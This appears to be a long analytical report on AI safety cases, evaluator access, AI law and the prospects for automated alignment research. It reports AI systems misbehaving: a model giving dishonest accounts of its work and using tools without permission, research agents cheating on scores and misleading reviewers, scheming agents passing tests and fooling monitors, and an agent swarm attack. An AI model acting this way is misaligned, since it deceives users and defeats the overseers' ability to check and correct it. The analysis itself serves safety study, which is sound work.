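OpenAI did narrow the range of uses for which it had to show the model was safe. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Limiting access is a sensible response to the risk that customers misuse Astra, but it does less to address AISI's result, because no one had asked the model to attack anything. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which were switched off for that test, might have blocked some of the attacks, but a convincing safety case would need evidence of how many.

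The testers' doubts didn't prove that releasing Astra was a mistake. Its test results could support a safety case for office work with explicit limits, but not for difficult cyber work where the limits were unclear.

Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had got worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

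In the refund agent's case, these faults would defeat several sub-claims. A customer can't meaningfully approve a request that the agent has described falsely, and approval offers no protection if the agent goes ahead without it. OpenAI could have tried to add safeguards, but it decided not to release the model. It still hoped to reuse the underlying base model for more reinforcement learning, so it didn't lose all its investment.

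In both decisions, OpenAI compared the new model with the previous one. Such comparisons help a company notice when a model gets worse, but they don't show that either model is safe enough. If one refund agent cheats 100 customers and its successor cheats 60, the successor is better but may still cheat far too many.

The comparisons also don't establish how much worse a new model can acceptably be. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November even though the model reported obstacles less honestly than GPT-6 Astra did. The decline may have been small enough to accept. If OpenAI had set a limit on dishonest reporting in advance, outsiders could check whether it had applied the same standard to both models.

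### Whether a safety case can stop a dangerous model

On 30 November, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, published an objection to this approach titled *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026). Westover considers a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company must stop development until it has dealt with their concerns.

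Westover mainly worries that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on judgement without clear principles, while under strong pressure to let development continue. A complicated case would also give them many places to resolve a doubt in the company's favour. He thinks they would probably end up approving a dangerous model. He adds that auditors might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, because the standard would be so hard to write down.

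He also objects that a safety case for one deployment leaves out other dangers, such as thieves stealing the method for building a model that the company has decided not to deploy. He prefers direct limits on the pace of AI research, and wants people to develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

This objection is strongest for a frontier model with broad access and much weaker for a narrow use. An auditor could reasonably accept that the refund agent can't pay strangers, because that claim is about ordinary software. Nobody has comparable evidence that a model able to break into well-defended systems will behave well in every situation.

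The best reply is that an incomplete case still shows which evidence is missing. Feakins and colleagues say that building an argument should help developers find gaps in their own work. For example, the table for the refund agent shows that the limit on payments is well supported, while the honesty of the agent's descriptions is not. The developer could then let the agent draft requests but have customers check and submit the store's form themselves.

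Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, disputes even this benefit. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that writing safety cases makes people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. People who have to argue for a conclusion may indeed stop looking for evidence against it. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper case collects evidence about risk throughout development. This would help only if the developer also recorded unfavourable evidence and someone with no stake in the release looked for what was missing.

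Finding a gap also does little good unless someone acts on it. In 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and had left many of the hazards they identified open or unclassified. Preparing the case should have been a chance to find the fault that led to the fire, but it became mostly paperwork.

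So Westover and his critics can both be right. Safety cases can help an honest developer find weaknesses and still give the public false confidence in a model that should not have passed. The outcome depends partly on whether an unsupported claim automatically blocks the next stage. OpenAI recently proposed shared checks across the industry, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports that the proposal leaves open what a developer would have to show to pass.

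OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to sell, is some evidence against Westover's prediction. But the decision was relatively easy. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, and Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because GPT-6.1 wouldn't have been good for users. A harder test of the approach would be a model that was popular with testers, far ahead of its rivals and unsafe in a way that customers would rarely notice.

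### The outside evaluators at OpenAI

The developer knows the most about its model but has the most to gain from approving it. Employees who disagree may have little choice but to leave. David Robinson, who led the writing of Astra's system card, resigned from OpenAI after its release. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that the companies aren't being nearly careful enough and that rules won't fix this without a change in culture. Robinson had an unusually close view of how the company reported on safety, though his resignation doesn't show that any particular result in the system card was wrong.

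In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that evaluators may, depending on their task, see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the people responsible for the work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives further terms.

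| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR proposed; a second study, of monitors, still needs a final agreement |
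| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal computations of models in training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's assignment resembles part of a safety case. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion by OpenAI's models: that training didn't reward it, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If the evidence supported all four, OpenAI would have much better grounds for trusting its models. However, a model that recognised the tests and left little reasoning to read could mislead Apollo on several of these claims at once.

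The publication rules are better than a company veto. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that.

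Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. In an NPR report that Head Topics reposted as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. If someone who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

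Mowshowitz points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also consider the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI had reportedly accused them of improperly sharing information during an outside safety project, so they are not neutral, but the terms of access largely support their complaint.

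Access to ordinary conversations matters because reviewers need to find problems that the developer left out of its safety case. An outsider reading internal messages before the Hugging Face attack might have recognized that the agents' message board was significant, which OpenAI's leaders did not. With only a list of claims to test, the outsider would probably have missed it too.

Evaluators' independence is another problem, since OpenAI chooses them and negotiates what they may see. Goodfire's position is especially awkward because OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly declined. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which may help, but they don't give evaluators the power to stop a release.

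### What the law requires

Governments can force a developer to act, but so far their laws mostly require assessments and disclosure. The European, Californian and New York laws all let the developer decide whether to release a model.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. If a model could pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must test it, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including by ordering a developer to restrict or recall a model. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the Commission's AI Office a report on a new model's risks, normally by its release. This report is the closest European equivalent to a safety case.

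The Act has separate duties for systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed's summary, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and describe any role that outside evaluators played.

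Some of the duties California places on large developers apply before release. Developers must regularly send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. OpenAI's framework for meeting the Californian and European rules covers internal deployment only when the risk is that a model could get around human oversight.

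New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It resembles California's law but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York acts and urges other states to adopt the safeguards they share.

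Some newer proposals would strengthen outside review. In September, Lehane wrote that two bills had passed California's legislature and were going to the governor. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors. Massachusetts was considering a requirement for independent audits. OpenAI says it supports these measures and wants Congress to make independent assessment mandatory nationwide. For now, its agreements with evaluators also help fulfil a commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six technology companies signed the accord in September, but nobody can enforce it in court.

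State officials have also turned to the courts. In September, Florida's attorney general sought an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until it had guardrails approved by a third party. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations. Such lawsuits could make developers more careful, but California's suit is about failures that have already happened.

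## Whether AI systems can do the remaining safety research

Nobody knows how to align a system far more capable than people, or how to check that it is aligned. One proposal is for people to do only the research needed to trust one generation of AI systems as researchers. Those systems would then help align the next generation, and so on, so people would not have to finish most of this work first.

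Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls the first trustworthy generation of AI systems an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". It would safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building it can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability), because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the MVP. He expects it to be much easier. Automating alignment research might also be the only approach fast enough while AI systems are speeding up capability research.

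People could still be involved at that point. Carlsmith reserves "hand-off" for a later stage, when people no longer do anything meaningful to ensure that the research is safe or good.

AI companies have already moved some way towards that stage. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides hand-over into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, or one or two in a thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. People still set the overall direction of research and decide which models to release.

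### The loop from one agent to the next

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at AISI, models the plan as a series of increasingly capable agents. The first, Agent 0, must not be scheming. Copies of Agent 0 work with people to find ways of aligning Agent 1 and to gather evidence about whether they have succeeded. They then combine all the evidence into one estimate:

P(Agent 1 is not scheming | evidence)

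If the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming, given the evidence, is high enough, the developer deploys it and puts it to work on aligning Agent 2. People do a smaller share of the research with each new agent. The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can align it.

The estimate also has to be accurate. If a developer estimates that each of 100 agents has a 95% chance of not scheming, about 95 of them should not be scheming. Because Agent 1 will help to judge Agent 2, the developer must also consider whether people can assess Agent 1's research well enough to trust the next estimate, since even an honest agent with poor judgement could cause errors in the estimates for Agent 2 and later agents.

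Small risks add up over many steps. Suppose the developer makes ten hand-overs and judges each one correctly with probability 0.95, and each mistake means trusting a scheming agent. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten hand-overs are correct is 0.95^10, or about 0.6. To have a 0.95 chance of getting all ten right, the developer would need to judge each one correctly with probability of about 0.995.

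The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, and the risk may change as the agents improve.

| Mistakes over ten hand-overs | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|
| Independent, with a 5% risk each time | 60% |
| 5% risk each time, including a 3% chance of one flaw that spoils all ten | 79% |
| 5% risk of one flaw that spoils all ten, and no other mistakes | 95% |
| Independent, with a risk that starts at 5% and halves each time | 90% |
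| Independent, with a risk that starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point each time | 37% |

If the steps in a project tend to fail for the same reason, a run with no errors is more likely, because there are fewer separate ways to fail. But if the shared flaw exists, the developer gets ten wrong answers in a row, and their agreement makes them look reliable.

Shared errors within a step are more damaging, because they can make the 95% figure too high. Suppose the developer gives an agent three tests, each of which a scheming agent has a 10% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all three. But suppose all three rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that lets the agent pass everything. The agent then has about a 5% chance of passing all three, which is about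 50 times what the developer would calculate by assuming the tests are independent.

The last two rows of the table show the main disagreement about the loop. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a hoped-for "Basin of Good Deference", in which agents that start out good enough improve their own alignment and judgement, so the risk falls with each generation. It tentatively estimates that such agents would have a better than 90% chance of managing the dangers with only a modest lead over other threats, perhaps a month. But it also says it is unclear whether this basin exists, how it works, or how hard it is to reach. The estimate mostly excludes the risk that the first agents are scheming.

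AISI's researchers expect alignment research to become harder to check as agents produce more complex work, which would increase the risk. Nobody has measured this trend across real generations of agents. Engels and colleagues found that oversight in games failed more often as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen grew. The loop is meant to keep the gap between successive agents small, but the gap between the agents and the people checking them still widens at every step.

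### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic has tested whether AI agents can reduce known faults in a model, which is one part of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten faults, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in data. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce it in a small open-weight model.

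The agents started from a survey of earlier research that other agents had compiled. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model and shared the result with the other agents. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

The score was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect performance that a method closed:

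closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For example, if the refund agent described its requests honestly on 60% of errands before training and 90% afterwards, the method would have closed 75% of the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all of them. If there were only two benchmarks, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score 40%. A method that made no progress on any one benchmark would score zero. The researchers disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark for each fault secret from the agents.

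For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on the secret benchmark. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the fault in simulated conversations with an automated auditor.

The researchers also gave 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. Giving new agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

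The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate performance. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as direct. They acknowledge that researchers at frontier companies might do better, that the benchmarks only approximate behaviour in use, and that the improvements might not survive extensive further training. Even so, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and each human researcher $150, so the agents could cheaply try far more ideas than people would.

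Another part of the experiment looks more like one step of the loop. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's alignment score to 65% with only about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

However, the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the score came from the same audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising for. That audit covered only the ten known faults. Nobody asked Sonnet 5 to estimate whether the resulting model was scheming, so the experiment tested the loop's method of improving a successor but not its method of deciding whether to trust one.

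### Two papers their original authors rejected

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much worse on research without a fixed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper.

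The agents' papers received scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

AI reviewers found many of the same weaknesses in the agents' work as the human experts did. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their papers and did not redesign the research. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

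After a few signals failed to detect the change in the data, an agent concluded that no such signal could work. This mistake would be especially dangerous in safety research, because an agent that reasoned the same way about a successor might try a few tests for scheming, find nothing, and declare the successor safe.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. When they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw much the same failures. Companies have since released more capable models, so the study provides little evidence of what agents will be able to do in 2027.

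### Problems with and without a checkable score

Since Opus 4.8 was the main model in both studies, the difference in results is probably due largely to the tasks. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research. In "number-go-up" research, success means improving a clear measurement. In "normal science", people judge experiments, predictions and mathematics by established methods. In "conceptual research", people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, because experiments and formal proofs don't settle the question.

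Anthropic's agents had a score to improve, and people had already done the difficult work of choosing the faults and benchmarks. The agents in the other study had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when an approach had failed, but experts could grade their answers. Deciding whether a new agent is scheming is harder still, because no reviewer already knows the answer.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic because much alignment research resembles normal science. He thinks agents could do huge amounts of it, including finding better ways to detect scheming and to check conceptual work. AISI's researchers reply that science often corrects its mistakes only after people have acted on them. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. A developer that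 wrongly trusts a powerful agent may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

Carlsmith's plan is most convincing where researchers can test a new detection method on cases with known answers, such as models they have trained to deceive. The plan is weaker if nobody knows whether these test cases resemble the real danger.

### Whether people would notice the errors

AISI's researchers argue that errors in automated alignment research could be harder to find than errors in human research, even if no agent is scheming. They give five reasons, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

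The best-supported reason is that agents may tend to make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, 98% of the agents' methods for fixing flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. For power-seeking, 95% used the same family of training methods. Human researchers might have converged too, since the agents were following the most influential published work. But Opus 4.8 also checked the agents' code and investigated suspected cheating, so the agents and their reviewers could have missed the same problems.

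The amount of research is also already a problem. Anthropic's agents produced 1,601 methods, too many for people to check by rerunning each one. The short papers made the methods easier to understand, but people still have to read them.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents learn to make errors that reviewers overlook. The model in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment learned to fool its judge. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. These counts include only the cases the monitor caught. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the results didn't support them.

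Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model taking it. The experts in the NeurIPS study easily recognised the agents' mistakes, but they had spent months on the same questions. A reviewer with only an hour might have missed some of the mistakes.

The remaining reason is that agents may eventually rely on arguments people can't follow. This prediction is about more capable systems, and neither experiment tests it. The methods in Anthropic's experiment mostly built on published techniques.

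GPT-6 Astra's weaker results on tasks described as safety research suggest that an agent could pass a test of general research ability and still do poor safety work.

### What has to come before hand-over

Redwood Research would hand safety work over to AI agents that are only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate it. The agents must not be scheming, must remain willing to accept correction from people, and must work faithfully and show good judgement on tasks that nobody can check. They don't have to be perfect, because they could improve themselves and their successors. Redwood Research still considers a rushed hand-over hugely risky and would much prefer more time. Carlsmith stresses that developers would have to give the agents enough time and computing power to do the research.

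AISI's researchers ask for more evidence before anyone relies on the agents' judgement. They say the developer would need to show either that good performance carries over to tasks that can't be checked, or that it has a scalable oversight method that can combine pieces of evidence that share errors, which existing methods can't yet do satisfactorily.

The two sides agree that the first agents must not be scheming and must do good work when nobody can check it. Even the first condition is hard to establish. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in public use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the first agents' remaining faults would shrink or grow over later generations.

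Developers could measure some of the conditions now. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in agents' work, such as a hidden weakness in code, and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airports test security staff in a similar way, by adding fictitious weapons to X-ray scans. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents' work.

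Without such a test, a long record of approvals is little evidence of careful review. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a record of accepted and rejected work can't show whether the reviewer was exercising judgement or approving automatically. If a developer planted 200 flaws and its human reviewers missed 30, it would know that they were not yet a dependable check on the agents.

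Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to list the decisions that only people may make, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. Companies would then plant flawed proposals from agents to check whether the people in charge reject them.

The hand-over proposal could therefore spare people much of the work of inventing ways to align systems far more capable than themselves. People would still have to learn how to recognise a scheming agent and find errors in its research. A developer could reasonably let AI systems look for a training method that makes the refund agent describe its requests more honestly, as long as people chose the tests and kept some of them secret from those systems. But the developer doesn't yet have the evidence to let AI systems decide whether the next refund agent is honest enough to release.

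## Whether deployment should wait for the research

Developers can't yet show that AI systems are fit to do the remaining safety research, so they have to decide what to deploy while much of that research is unfinished. People disagree about what should wait. Some would hold back superintelligence, and some would hold back the next frontier model. Others would hold back very little and put their effort into catching failures or recovering from them. Few of them would object to the current refund agent, which has a short list of permitted actions. They disagree mostly about the more capable models that might later run it.

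### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, goes further and holds that all AI development should stop until someone has solved the alignment problem (quoted in Großmann, 2026, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*).

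The case for a ban rests on Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that developers may not get a second attempt. A developer can repay customers the refund agent has cheated, but may be unable to correct anything after losing control of a far more capable system, so the evidence of safety has to come first.

This position requires the most from alignment research. Researchers would need a method that works on existing models and a convincing reason to expect it to work on far more capable ones. Governments would also need ways to enforce the ban. They could agree to cap the number of calculations in a training run and track AI chips to check that nobody exceeds the cap. People could keep using existing applications.

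Nobody has defined how much agreement would count as consensus, though, and researchers who can't experiment on a superintelligence might never reach it. The ban could then become permanent without anyone having decided that it should. Some politicians do want it to be permanent. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence, regardless of research results, and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

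### Slowing development so that safety can keep up

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, they asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. This is a smaller request than calling for an immediate slowdown, because they asked only that governments become able to slow this research.

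In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked for an actual slowdown because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a misaligned swarm of agents could behave. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want to halt training. Under his proposal, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits with their governments' help, and those governments would then try to persuade authoritarian governments to join.

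His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law. According to Common Dreams, developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block a model it considered unsafe. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 120 days. A 14-day wait would keep each model out of AI research for about 12% of its time as the newest model, and a 90-day wait for 75%. If the developer finished a new model every 30 days, even the 14-day wait would cover about 47% of that time. A fixed wait therefore has more effect as progress accelerates, which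 is when its supporters most want one. But the developer could keep using the previous model for research during the wait, so the overall slowdown would be smaller than these percentages. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considers even the longer waits too short, and says AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's proposals.

Slowing down requires less research in advance than ending a ban would. For each new model, the developer needs enough alignment, monitoring and evaluation research to judge that model, and work on its distant successors can wait. Rodriguez (2026), in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, compares two ways of imposing the delay. One is a checkpoint, where a developer whose model has a dangerous ability must prove it can control the model before making it more powerful. This delay lasts exactly as long as the problem does, but the proof depends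 on tests, and models can recognise when they are being tested. The dangerous model also exists by then, so someone could steal it.

A speed limit, such as a slowly rising cap on computing power, applies before anyone has built a dangerous model and doesn't depend on safety tests. But it becomes less effective as engineers find ways to get more capability from the same chips. As long as safety tests remain unreliable, that weakness may be easier to accept than relying on the tests.

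### Deploying in steps and learning from use

OpenAI has long described its approach as iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and fixing problems as they appear. Real use can reveal failures that laboratory tests miss, as OpenAI found when its employees began working with a model trained for long tasks. The developer of the refund agent might start with 1,000 customers who each give it ten errands. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 errands would have a 63% chance of appearing, and would probably cost the affected customer a few hundred dollars. If the fault appeared, the developer could fix it before releasing the agent to a million people.

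In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because a new ability has little effect until organisations build products around it and rearrange their work. People would therefore have time to notice problems and respond with familiar methods such as auditing and monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that attempts to restrict AI to a few trusted companies would make society more fragile.

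The history of self-driving cars offers some support. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit two years later. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, after one had dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. The harm in both cases stayed local, and the companies responsible lost their place in the market.

Before the first step, this approach needs evaluation and monitoring good enough to catch failures while few people are affected. It also needs robustness research before any release the developer can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. It doesn't need a method for aligning superintelligence.

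Surveys of how deeply firms use AI mostly support the claim that adoption is slow, though OpenAI brought its dots to a much cheaper plan in only three months. AI developers also adopt their own models almost at once, so slow adoption by hospitals and shops would do little to slow AI research.

### Putting institutions and resilience first

Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, doesn't think researchers can solve alignment once and for all. People disagree about what AI should be aligned with, and their values change, partly because they use AI. Researchers have proved that even if the target were fixed, no general procedure could determine, for every possible system, whether it will always meet that target. Individually aligned systems can also cause harm together.

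If a million honest refund agents each filed a valid claim, they might overwhelm the stores' staff, and the stores might stop matching prices for anyone. Großmann points out that many institutions rely on the effort it takes to submit a comment, an application or a legal filing, and that AI removes this obstacle. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. All the models in the experiment had been trained to follow Claude's constitution.

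On this view, the urgent research is about how people, institutions and AI systems affect one another. Großmann wants developers and institutions to monitor AI's effects after deployment, prepare to respond together when harm appears, and keep the people who deploy agents responsible for what the agents do. Waiting for an alignment solution that may never come could delay these measures.

The mathematical results concern guarantees that cover every case, so they don't rule out good evidence about a particular system. Großmann accepts that researchers may solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. The refund agent's developer doesn't need a proof about all possible agents. The argument that alignment isn't sufficient is more convincing, because it applies even if alignment research succeeds. However, resilience also has a limit, because a society can recover only from a disaster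 it survives.

### Whether failures will be small enough to learn from

Learning from use works well when something limits the damage from each failure, as the software around the refund agent does. No comparable limit exists for a model that can break into well-defended computer systems. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He estimated that this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The period his forecast covers runs until September 2027.

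Großmann is sceptical of waiting for alignment but also doubts that failures will stay small. A system that copies itself can spread a single fault, and competition may reward less aligned behaviour.

The Hugging Face attack shows that developers can learn a great deal from failures before the public uses a model. It led to pauses, new safeguards and a change of mind by Amodei, though nearly all the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Defenders of learning from use can reply that the attack, which injured nobody, was the kind of warning they expect. But because developers can learn such lessons before release, the lessons are a weak argument for releasing a model early.

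### Whether the research needs more capable models

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks the proposal made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree.

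The history of the field partly supports him. Debate has worked better with recent models than it did in 2022, and researchers couldn't have studied control over the chain of thought, which GPT-6 Astra has, in a model without it. But Amodei and his co-authors had already described reward hacking and scalable oversight in 2016, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering out dangerous training data on models far smaller than the frontier models of the time. Researchers could have done some useful work during a pause in 2023, though probably much less than they could do now.

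Amodei considers current models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well. If he is right, researchers would still have plenty to study during a halt to building more capable models, so his argument against the 2023 pause removes one of the main objections to a pause today.

Amodei still rejects a delay for three other reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it can be built safely, or how he would find out in time if he were wrong.

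### Whether companies would use a delay for safety

Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment. Anthropic has made a small delay of this kind, moving the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, at least six weeks later. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

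So a company can use a delay to work on safety, at least when its chief executive has publicly promised to. But the figures come from Anthropic, and they measure how much work was done rather than how much it reduced risk. Fixing security holes makes a model harder to steal or lose control of, but it doesn't make the model honest.

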